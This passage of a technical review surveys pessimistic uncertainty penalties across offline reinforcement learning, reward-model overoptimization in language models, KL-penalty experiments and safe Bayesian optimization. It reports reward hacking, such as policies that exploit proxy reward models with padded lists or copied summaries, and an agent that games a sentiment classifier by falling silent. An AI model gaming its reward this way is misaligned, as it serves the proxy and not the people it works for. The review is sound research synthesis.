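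The proof covers infinitely wide networks that differ only in their starting weights. To check that the fault is easy to produce, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 random simulations with linear models and small datasets. After they excluded runs in which value learning could diverge, 221 runs had a bonus at at least one point. These were artificial problems with random rewards, so the figure does not measure how often the fault occurs in practice.

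Benchmark results suggest that the choice between shared and independent targets matters. In the AntMaze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot learns from recordings of wandering along arbitrary paths, then must cross a maze with a reward only at the goal. Both shared-target versions that Ghasemipour and colleagues tried failed completely on these tasks, with either four or 64 networks. The code for the shared and independent versions differs by two lines. The table gives scores for the largest maze, with two sets of recordings.

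| Method | "Play" recordings | "Diverse" recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 39.6 | 47.5 |
| Four networks, independent targets | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| 64 networks, independent targets | 72.6 | 71.4 |

On the easier running tasks, four networks trained on a shared mean-minus-deviation target did worse than a single network. With four networks, a shared target set to the minimum of their values worked as well as independent targets, but with 64 networks the shared minimum's performance dropped sharply on seven of 12 datasets.

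Independent targets ensure only that the lower bound is below the networks' average, which can still be far too high if the networks share errors. The best results on the mazes came from subtracting four or eight standard deviations, and the researchers chose these multiples by performance. In many cases they also added a term from conservative Q-learning, which they found necessary when the recordings covered a narrow range of behaviour.

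Training 64 separate networks takes a lot of compute, so Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three kinds of ensemble that need less. One gives a single network many output heads, which made training about eight times as fast as with 64 separate networks, but ensemble members that share most of their weights are likely to make the same errors. These three kinds were competitive on the running tasks but failed on the mazes for most settings.

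### Conservatism without a direct subtraction

*Dealing with the Unknown* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) extends conservative Q-learning by lowering values in unfamiliar states and raising them in recorded ones. It avoids subtracting an uncertainty estimate from the value because the result depends heavily on the estimate's quality and on a weight that is hard to choose. The method still uses ensemble disagreement to decide which states are unfamiliar, but it divides each state's disagreement by the total over a sample, so multiplying every uncertainty estimate by ten would change nothing. A separate weight sets how strongly values are lowered and raised.

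Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also subtracted a penalty for uncertainty, but found that penalising only the targets computed from recorded data was not enough, because the networks still extrapolated badly to actions missing from the records. The researchers therefore trained the networks on actions chosen by the current policy as well, lowering each action's value in proportion to how much the networks' estimates of it differed. They gave this penalty a large weight at first, because early uncertainty estimates are inaccurate, and reduced it as training proceeded.

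COMBO, which avoids uncertainty estimates by using conservative value updates inside a learned dynamics model, had a published average of 64.1 on the 12 running datasets, against 36.7 for MOPO. Lu and colleagues later reached 65.2 with tuned uncertainty penalties, so much of COMBO's advantage may have come from MOPO's poor settings rather than from avoiding uncertainty estimates.

On tasks with a simulated hand, the tuned penalties still did worse than conservative Q-learning. With expert recordings, they scored 50.6 at twirling a pen and 23.3 at hammering, compared with 107.0 and 86.7 for conservative Q-learning. Lu and colleagues suspect that the dynamics model failed to predict the rare rewards in these tasks. If so, the low scores are evidence against the model, and we can infer little from them about the penalty.

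A newer approach replaces the penalty with a pessimistic choice among models. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, rank the dynamics models in an ensemble by the value each predicts for the next step. They keep the lowest few and average their predictions, giving lower ones more weight in proportion to exp(−value/λ). The adversary's distribution in the pessimistic reward for language models has the same form. Lin and colleagues report superior benchmark performance with fixed settings, which is some evidence that pessimism can work without separate tuning for each task. However, their guarantee of a lower bound requires the true dynamics to be in the ensemble with high probability, which nobody can check from the records alone.

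### Long practice runs without a penalty

The strongest recent challenge to penalties comes from Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their method, NEUBAY, trains a policy with memory to do well on average across 100 learned models, so that it can adapt once it is running. It averaged 80.1 on the 12 running datasets, compared with 83.6 for the best conservative method and 70.3 for MOPO. (These datasets are a newer version of the ones Lu and colleagues used.)

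Ni and colleagues also added an uncertainty penalty to their method and varied its weight. They divided the uncertainty by its average over each dataset to make the weights comparable.

| Penalty weight | Average on 12 running datasets | Average on four maze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 12.0 |

The averages hide large differences between datasets. Adding a penalty raised the score on one Hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8, but even a small penalty ruined performance on the mazes. Without a penalty, NEUBAY was already well behind the best model-based method there, scoring 28.8 against 64.9 across the six maze datasets. Ni and colleagues found that NEUBAY did best with poor-quality data, or with mediocre data that covered a fair range of behaviour.

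NEUBAY still uses uncertainty estimates to decide when to end a practice run. It stops when the networks' disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recordings. This rule depends only on how disagreement ranks states, so multiplying every estimate by the same factor would have no effect. Many runs lasted hundreds of steps. Stopping them earlier, at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the recordings, cut the average score on the running tasks to 22.5, because the policy then depended more on inflated value estimates for what came after the run.

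Ni and colleagues use a choice between two slot machines to illustrate the benefit of adapting. The records cover only the first machine. A policy with a large enough penalty always plays that machine, while the policy without a penalty briefly tries the second and keeps playing it if it pays better. Trying the unknown option is sensible when a bad trial costs only a little money, but a hospital could not do this if the untested treatment might kill the patient.

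### A penalty with the right order and the wrong size

In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested the released model of RWM-U, a recent MOPO-style method for a four-legged robot. RWM-U subtracts the disagreement among five networks from the reward. Over predictions of up to 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, higher than in any of the tests by Lu and colleagues. But the true value was within one standard deviation of the prediction only 4.6% of the time, when it should have been 68%.

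Even for a single step, the standard deviation had to be 6.6 times larger to give the right coverage. The necessary factor rose to 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368. Singh found two causes related to the way the ensemble works:

- The five networks share a common trunk that contains 89% of each one's parameters. Fully separate networks had a better ratio of error to disagreement, although they also had more parameters in total.
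- At each step, the released code gives all five networks their average prediction as the next input, so their predictions cannot drift apart. When each network continued from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

Singh then used nine recordings to fit a separate multiplier for each prediction length, and tested the multipliers on the tenth. With this correction, one standard deviation again covered the expected share of cases. At 100 steps, two standard deviations still covered only 84% of cases instead of 95%, because very large errors were too common. When Singh repeated this with models tested on recordings they had never seen, the multipliers gave acceptable coverage in only 72 of 180 checks.

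MOPO's theory requires the penalty to cover the error of a single step, so the factor of 6.6 is the most relevant. A larger penalty weight could compensate for this factor if it were the same everywhere. Singh trained no policies and studied one robot with one gait, so it is unknown how much these errors would harm a real controller.

Other recent papers also treat the size of the penalty as the weak point. *UNIQ* (2026) uses conformal prediction to rescale ensemble disagreement because its typical size varies between tasks. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that trains policies with several degrees of pessimism and chooses among them in each state once the system is running. This avoids fixing a single penalty weight in advance but requires trials in the real environment.

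### Tuning against the simulator

Agents often score well with uncertainty estimates that are far too small. This may not mean that accurate estimates matter less than the proofs imply, because developers usually choose the penalty weight and other settings by running policies in the simulator. Ni and colleagues state that they tuned their settings this way and reported the best result for each dataset, following common practice. Their results do partly support the idea that accuracy matters less, since any penalty weight from 0 to 0.2 gave nearly the same average on the running tasks.

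Testing in the simulator lets researchers correct the scale of the uncertainty estimate. The clinic that subtracted 40 standard deviations would have needed to know the true benefits to choose that number. Someone who uses offline learning because trials are dangerous has no simulator, or at least none as accurate as the one that defines a benchmark.

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, measured how methods perform when such testing is limited. For each method and dataset, they trained 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the published ranges. They then simulated a developer who has eight of these policies and a limited number of trial runs to find the best one. On every task other than running, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO ranked sixth or lower out of ten methods and did worse than imitating the recorded behaviour, however many trial runs were allowed.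 Their developers had originally evaluated them only on running tasks. Poor uncertainty penalties cannot explain all of these results, because COMBO does not use one. Jackson and colleagues got better results with MOPO's dynamics model by training the policy on it with a different algorithm.

A few trial runs can also mislead. Jackson and colleagues found policies that were mediocre on average but whose best runs beat the best runs of policies with higher averages. At first, as the simulated developer tried each policy once, it became more likely to prefer one of these mediocre policies. A developer worried about rare accidents would need far more runs, because a policy with a high average score can still occasionally fail badly.

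In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) try to choose every setting from the recorded data alone. They add the squared error of the ensemble's average prediction to the variance among its members, with both measured relative to the predicted noise. They choose the model settings that keep this sum small and its two parts roughly equal. If the error is much larger than the variance, the ensemble is overconfident. They then choose the remaining settings, which can include a penalty weight, by the performance the learned models predict.

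In their experiments, predicted performance had less than a quarter of the average error of a standard evaluation method, and the choice of settings was competitive with tuning in the simulator. They also prove that regret is at most

$$2R_{\max}\,\sup_\pi\sqrt{1-\exp\!\big(-I_\pi/(1-\gamma)\big)},$$

where R_max is the largest possible regret and I_π is the expected KL divergence of the learned models from the true dynamics, averaged over the states and actions that policy π visits. With γ = 0.99, a divergence of 0.01 gives a limit of 1.59 R_max, which rules nothing out. Lowering the limit to 0.2 R_max requires a divergence of about 0.0001.

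The theorem needs this divergence to be small for every policy, but Fellows and colleagues estimate the error part on the recorded data. An ensemble's variance could match its error on that data, and the ensemble could still be overconfident in the states the learned policy visits. Fellows and colleagues expect the members to disagree more in poorly covered regions, which would help the developer notice the problem, but disagreement would not reveal an error that the members share. Choosing the setting with the highest predicted performance also brings back the optimizer's curse.

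*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) presents a method that learns when to hold buses at stops from records of buses that nobody held. To select a policy from the records, the paper ranks policies trained with different settings by the average value that each policy's own value network predicted. The rank correlation with actual performance was 0.67. Part of this correlation may come from separating complete failures from the rest, because some settings produced policies that learned nothing useful and also had low predicted values. Such a ranking is useful to an operator who cannot test every policy on real passengers, though choosing among the policies that work is a harder test.

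## Experiments with language models

Researchers who study offline reinforcement learning can measure a policy's true performance in a simulator. There is no such simulator for a chatbot's answers, because their quality depends on human judgement. An optimization experiment needs grades for many thousands of answers, so most experiments with language models use a large reward model in place of human judges.

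### A gold reward model and its proxies

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the standard design:

1. Take a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treat its scores as the truth. This is the gold model.
2. Have a language model write pairs of answers, and let the gold model label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. Train smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
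4. Optimize answers against a proxy and record the gold model's scores for them.

The experiments used two methods to optimize the proxy score. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the initial one. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so 1,000 samples correspond to 5.9 nats and 60,000 to 10.0. The gold scores followed two simple curves:

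$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly further optimization erodes them. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and the score falls to 1.16 by 60,000 samples. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and halving β doubles the highest score and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

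If a proxy's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, harder selection would not cause such a fall. The true score would still rise, but more slowly than the proxy score, and half as fast if truth and noise had equal variances. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops improving answers. An error bar measured on ordinary answers would not reflect this error.

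The results of Gao and colleagues also cast doubt on KL divergence as a measure of how far optimization has gone. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Training with the penalty settled at a smaller divergence, as early stopping would, and the gap between proxy and gold scores there was wider than without the penalty. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

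The experiment counts whatever the gold model prefers as good, so it cannot detect errors that the gold model shares with its proxies, such as overrating confident nonsense. Gao and colleagues list this kind of correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to human feedback.

Later work has extended the curves to other methods and larger models. Direct Preference Optimization and its relatives train no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits results from these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters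 and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It derived a new formula from an upper bound on performance, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

### Ensembles trained on synthetic labels

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used the gold-and-proxy design to test whether pessimism prevents the fall. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the gold model had 7 billion. Each ensemble contained five proxies that started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data, differing only in the random initial values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

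The researchers compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues later showed that all three are limits or approximations of a single pessimistic formula. In many experiments, the researchers randomly flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers (8.4 nats), the gold score did not fall under the two pessimistic rules, but it did fall under the mean when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat the average single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

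Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced the fall but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single proxy and no pessimism, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the proxies disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance among them grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised their mean, but only by about 20% when the objective also penalised variance. The penalty kept the policy among answers on which the proxies agreed. Most penalty weights worked about equally well, whereas offline reinforcement learning often required careful tuning.

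### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Gleave and Irving found only a weak correlation between disagreement and error, and suspected that ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model are too alike. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

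They built two kinds of five-member ensemble from these. The members of a pretrain ensemble come from different pretraining runs. The members of a finetune ensemble share one pretraining run and differ only in fine-tuning.

All 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks. Models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate the answers the others picked. A finetune ensemble can therefore give an answer a high score mainly because its members share errors from pretraining.

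On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often the selected summary beat one from the language model before optimization, according to a larger reward model. These are the results for the largest reward models:

| Reward used to select the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean score | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean score | 90.0% |

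The choice of pessimistic rule mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives. Subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly with smaller reward models on the summarization task.

Reinforcement learning again exposed more failures. The larger reward model's scores sometimes fell while the training objective improved. This happened most often with single models and least often with pretrain ensembles. A separate language model, which had not learned from the same preference data, detected more of these failures than the larger reward model. This supports the worry that a gold model trained on the same data as the proxies can share their errors.

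### Errors that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at the answers themselves. They found several habits that reinforcement learning had exaggerated and that every ensemble member rewarded:

- A chatbot trained to be helpful wrote lists in about half of its answers. In the human preference data, only about 8% of answers were lists, and raters had not favoured them.
- Summaries trained for quality became twice as long and copied much more from the original post. Raters had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying.
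- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

The pretrain ensemble produced these habits much as its individual members did. The members agreed with one another, so there was too little disagreement to signal a problem, and subtracting a multiple of that disagreement would have changed little. Afrin and Shihab later proved that an error shared by all members cannot be detected from their scores alone.

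The factual summaries show that different starting points may not help even in principle, because every model can learn that a short summary contains few mistakes. On this task, ensembles brought only small improvements, and the two kinds of ensemble performed about equally well.

According to Eisenstein and colleagues, the ensembles fail because their members disagree about answers near the boundary between good and bad, but may all extrapolate in the same direction far from the training data. Optimization pushes answers away from the boundary, toward the region where the members agree because of this shared extrapolation rather than evidence.

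### Why the two ensemble studies sound different

Coste and colleagues concluded that pessimism practically eliminates over-optimization in best-of-n sampling, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. The amount of searching does not explain the difference, since Coste and colleagues searched through far more answers.

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
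|---|---|---|
| Source of preference labels | Gold model, sometimes with random flips | People |
| Difference between members | Fine-tuning seed | Pretraining or fine-tuning seed |
| Largest best-of-n search | 12,500 answers | 64 answers |
| Judge of the result | The gold model that made the labels | A larger reward model and a separate language model |
| Inspection for shared habits | A few sample answers | Five habits tracked through training |

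The labels probably matter most. Synthetic noise creates the kind of error that an ensemble handles best. A randomly flipped label is as likely to favour a short answer as a long one, so the ensemble members learn no consistent mistake from the flips, and their individual errors partly cancel. People's mild preference for longer summaries, however, pushes every comparison in the same direction, so all members learn it.

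Despite their different conclusions, both studies found that ensembles beat single reward models, and both found over-optimization in reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues did not test ensembles whose members had different pretraining. They also measured success by the gold score, which would not fall if the gold model favored the same flawed outputs as the policy.

### Pessimistic best-of-N selection

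Both ensemble studies date from 2023 and used models that are now far behind the state of the art. Most of the more recent tests also used small models, but some isolate the effect of pessimism better.

Afrin and Shihab compared ways of combining five judges to pick the best of 32 solutions to each school mathematics problem. They gave every method the same solutions and checked the final answers exactly, so measured correctness did not depend on another reward model. They chose the penalty weight without access to the 120 test problems.

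No rule clearly beat the plain mean in this test, so subtracting disagreement added little or nothing. The largest estimated gain was 0.8 percentage points, or one more correct answer in 120, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 4.2 points. Averaging five judges instead of using one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the selected solutions.

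The model that wrote the solutions had only 360 million parameters and solved 3% of the problems per attempt. For 59% of the problems, none of its solutions was correct, so no selection rule could succeed on them. A test with a stronger model might find a difference that this test was too small to detect.

Liu and colleagues calculated a lower confidence bound from the statistics of the preference data rather than from ensemble disagreement. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, their 95% intervals contained the true values 94.8% to 95.8% of the time. The simulated rewards were exactly linear in known features, so this confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether real rewards have that form. With real language-model data, they report that ranking answers by the lower bound can improve on ordinary best-of-N selection.

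*From Curiosity to Caution* similarly starts from the view that reward models are accurate only on typical answers. Its method subtracts from the reward a penalty designed to identify atypical answers. The experiments cover school mathematics, competition mathematics and difficult reasoning tasks, and compare selecting answers by the reward alone, by the penalty alone, and by both. Testing the penalty alone is a useful control because preferring typical answers might improve accuracy even if the penalty doesn't measure the reward model's error.

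### Training with a variance-weighted penalty

Pessimism can also change the training objective. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiplied the KL penalty on each answer by the variance σ² of its estimated reward:

$$r(x,y)-\sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the new policy and π₀ the original one. The policy can move freely toward answers whose rewards are well known, but is penalised more for favouring uncertain ones. Like the variance rule for rewards, this penalty is very sensitive to an understated σ.

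In their main test, the researchers measured σ² with an ensemble of ten reward models and judged the results with a larger reward model. They trained the small language model GPT-2 eighty times with the ordinary KL penalty and eighty times with the variance-weighted one. The average reward was about the same, 0.31 with the ordinary penalty and 0.34 with the variance-weighted one. But 29% of the ordinary runs ended up worse than the original model, compared with 5% of the variance-weighted runs. A developer who can do only one training run would benefit from that reliability even without a higher average.

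The comparison does not fully isolate the value of knowing which answers are uncertain. Weighting the KL penalty by σ² also changes the penalty's overall strength, unless σ² averages one. A uniformly stronger or weaker penalty might have produced part of the improvement.

Banerjee and colleagues ran further tests with larger policies, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. A language model judged each text and gave it a range of possible scores. The researchers drew the training reward at random from that range and defined the true reward as its midpoint. The share of runs that ended worse than the original model fell from 36% to 7% in one case, and from 29% to 24% in two others.

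These results show what the method can do when its uncertainty estimate is correct. The stated variance equaled the variance of the noise, and no error could lie outside the judge's range. Only the GPT-2 experiment tested an uncertainty estimate that might be wrong.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) replaces the ensemble with a single reward model that outputs an interval for each answer. The method calibrates these intervals with conformal prediction and gives answers with wide intervals less influence on training. This takes less compute than running several reward models. But the paper notes that a policy in training inevitably produces answers outside the reward model's training distribution, and ordinary conformal guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration data. The intervals could therefore lose their coverage during training.

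### Mixtral with a fixed KL budget

The experiments so far concern errors in the reward. Cohen and colleagues tested the other estimate that safety can depend on, the base policy's probabilities. They used Mixtral, an open language model from December 2023 trained only to predict text, as both the base policy and part of the environment.

The agent plays a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral plays the student. After each student reply, a small classifier rates how positive it sounds, and the agent receives that rating as a reward between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens. Friendly teaching should earn a good reward, but so might other behaviour that makes the student's replies score well.

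A KL penalty with a fixed weight was difficult to use. With a low weight, the agent ignored the penalty after finding a rewarding strategy, and with a high weight, it learned nothing. The researchers therefore built a policy that could not exceed a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode. This limit is stricter than the usual penalty, and even 20 nats spread over 256 tokens is less than 0.08 nats per token.

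With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the classifier rated each empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Short turns left room for more turns, and the agent switched from double to single spacing to fit in more rewards. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same strategy but could not always maintain it.

The agent used most of its budget in the first few replies. Silence is improbable at the start of a conversation, but after several empty replies Mixtral predicts more of them, so continuing uses almost none of the budget. The imitator theorem relies on the same pattern, in which the agent uses budget once to switch behaviour and needs little more to continue.

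Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts and choose the one with the better teacher:

| Comparison | First policy preferred | Second policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 84.7% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 82.3% |

With the same total divergence budget, longer conversations had about the same share of empty replies at 10 nats and a larger share at 20 nats, even though their average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track the total divergence over an episode, not the average per token.

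### What the budget says about human behaviour

Cohen and colleagues argue that the limit on the agent's divergence from Mixtral did not also limit its divergence from the people whose writing Mixtral imitates, as it would need to do to be reassuring. If a policy always does something that people do with probability p, its divergence from them is at least log(1/p). For this to be no more than 10 nats, people would have to do it in at least one in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student's friendly remarks with silence. The agent therefore probably diverged from human behaviour by more than 10 nats while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral.

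The figure of 22,000 is exact only for an agent that always behaves this way, and the 10-nat agent did not. If it fell silent in half of its conversations, a divergence of 10 nats would be compatible with a human frequency as low as one in 2 billion. The argument would then hold only if people fell silent even less often, which is harder to judge by intuition. Nobody measured the human frequency, so the experiment supports the conclusion but does not establish it.

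Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also leaves one premise of the theorem untested. The theorem assumes that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple to describe, because "maximise this reward" is a short instruction. Silence was probably the best strategy here, but it is simple for an unrelated reason. The results support the rest of the argument, which is that an imitator gives some probability to simple behaviour that people would avoid, and that an optimizer can find and amplify this behaviour.

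The evidence comes from three agents with a budget of 20 nats and three with a budget of 10. The researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat agent because it earned less reward. Discarding it is reasonable in a study of what strong optimization does, but the results therefore do not show how often training would produce the problem. The harm was also mild, since an unhelpful silence is much less serious than the loss of control that motivates the theorem.

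### KL penalties in deployed models

In October 2024, Cohen and colleagues described all leading language models as trained with a KL penalty toward a predictive base model. Technical reports from 2025 show that developers no longer agree on its value. DeepSeek kept a KL penalty in the reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1. ByteDance and Tsinghua University dropped it from their training method DAPO, arguing that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Mistral AI dropped it for its reasoning model Magistral because the model being trained diverged substantially anyway, and storing a second copy for comparison was not worth the computation. DeepSeek's later report on V3.2 describes a penalty whose strength varies by subject and which can be weak or absent for mathematics.

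These decisions are less risky than they would be with a learned reward model, because much of the reward for reasoning models comes from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Accurate checks leave fewer errors for the policy to exploit, although a program can still pass incomplete tests without doing what its user wanted. Developers still need learned judges for open-ended answers, so the original reason for the penalty still applies there.

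Developers have treated the KL penalty mainly as a way to keep training stable and preserve earlier skills, and they judge it by its effect on performance. None of the reasons given for dropping it concerns the accuracy of the base policy's probabilities. Better performance without the penalty is weak evidence about whether it would have prevented a rare harmful action.

Developers publish even less about uncertainty in their reward models. The 2025 reports on R1, Magistral and V3.2 do not give error bars for rewards or show how these change during training. Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3 mentions reward models made by averaging the weights of several others. This is related to using an ensemble, but the averaged model gives a single score and no measure of disagreement. Ensembles are the main research method for estimating reward uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ*, but *Uncertainty-Aware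 Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* describes the use of such estimates in training as still limited. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the developers of deployed systems use pessimistic rewards, or whether the underlying uncertainty estimates would be accurate for the answers that training produces.

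## Experiments with safe exploration

Safe exploration is easier to score than a chatbot's answers because researchers know the true function in a simulation and can check whether it was above the safety threshold at every input the system tried. Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt this way. SafeOpt's safety proof requires β, the multiplier on its error bars, to be larger than the function's norm, but Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation that computed β from the proof. β was 2 in a project that tuned a quadrotor's controller, 3 in two robotics papers and 4 in another.

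### A fixed multiplier of two

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the uncertainty band without an optimizer. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with a norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process to each dataset and checked whether the function stayed inside the band with β = 2. On average, a function left the band in 2,727 of its 10,000 datasets, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

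The standard deviation exceeds the mean because the counts cluster at the two extremes. For counts between 0 and 10,000 with this mean, the largest possible standard deviation is about 4,450, reached only if every count is either 0 or 10,000. So the band held in nearly all datasets for many functions and failed in nearly all datasets for others. If the spread reflects differences between functions, there is about a 90% chance that two datasets from the same function would agree on whether the band held, compared with 60% if all functions were equally difficult.

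Each engineer has only one machine, so the 27% average may not match any engineer's actual risk. If the machine's function is difficult, the band will probably fail again on a new dataset.

The location of the data explains part of this pattern. All the measurements came from inputs between 0 and 1, so three quarters of the interval had none. Far from the data, the prediction returns to zero and the band returns to ±2, so a function that exceeds 2 there leaves the band regardless of the noise. This makes the test harsher than SafeOpt's normal use, which relies mostly on the band near measured inputs.

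The Gaussian process used the same kernel and length scale that had generated the functions, so the failures came from the scaling alone.

Fiedler and colleagues then ran SafeOpt itself with β = 2 on 100 functions. On the worst function, it tried at least one unsafe input in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. On average across all the functions, it did so in 3.95% of runs. With the proved β and the true norm, SafeOpt never tried an unsafe input on any of the functions.

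### When the norm bound is wrong

The proved β is only as reliable as the norm the designer enters. The table compares several choices of this norm for functions whose true norm is 10. A final performance of 100% means the system found the maximum, and 0% means it did no better than the safety threshold.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
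|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Proved β, assumed norm 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Proved β, assumed norm 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Proved β, assumed norm 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz-only method | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

For any function, the proof guarantees that at most 1% of runs will be unsafe. With an assumed norm of 2.5, an average of 0.86% of runs were unsafe, so a designer who tested the system on randomly chosen functions would conclude that it met the target. But on the worst function, more than 13% of runs were unsafe.

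The table also shows why developers prefer a small multiplier. Even with the correct norm, 30% of runs never started exploring, and doubling the assumed norm as a precaution raised this to 68%.

A wrong kernel can also cause violations. When Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale four times too long, SafeOpt with the proved β tried unsafe inputs again. Their paper reports violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the worst function's rate cannot be below the average.

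### Safety from a Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz-only method in the last row of the table, called LoSBO, takes the uncertainty estimate out of the safety rule. It keeps SafeOpt's rule for admitting new inputs but replaces the Gaussian process's lower bound with y − E, where y is the measured value and E is the largest possible noise. After a measurement at x, LoSBO therefore admits another input x′ if

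$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ \ge\ h,$$

where L is again the Lipschitz constant and h the safety threshold. If L and E are correct, every trial is safe with certainty and not just with high probability.

For example, if h is 0, y is 0.6, E is 0.1 and L is 2, LoSBO allows every input within 0.25 of the tested one. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose which of these inputs to try next. A wrong kernel or multiplier β can therefore slow the search but cannot make it unsafe, so engineers can tune β during a run.

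LoSBO had no violations and the best average performance in the table, but the tests suited it. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%. They chose starting points whose values were above the threshold by at least E, which made it easy for LoSBO to take a first step. In their main comparisons, the noise never exceeded 0.01. With larger noise, LoSBO would have to subtract a larger E from every measurement, and its safety rule does not average repeated measurements to reduce the noise. There is also no proof that LoSBO will find a good input. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly on some functions, though they did not encounter one.

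SafeOpt and LoSBO search over a grid of inputs, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. A grid-free version of LoSBO did slightly worse than the original in one dimension but still outperformed SafeOpt with the proved β. Fiedler and colleagues also ran the grid-free version on test functions with up to ten dimensions.

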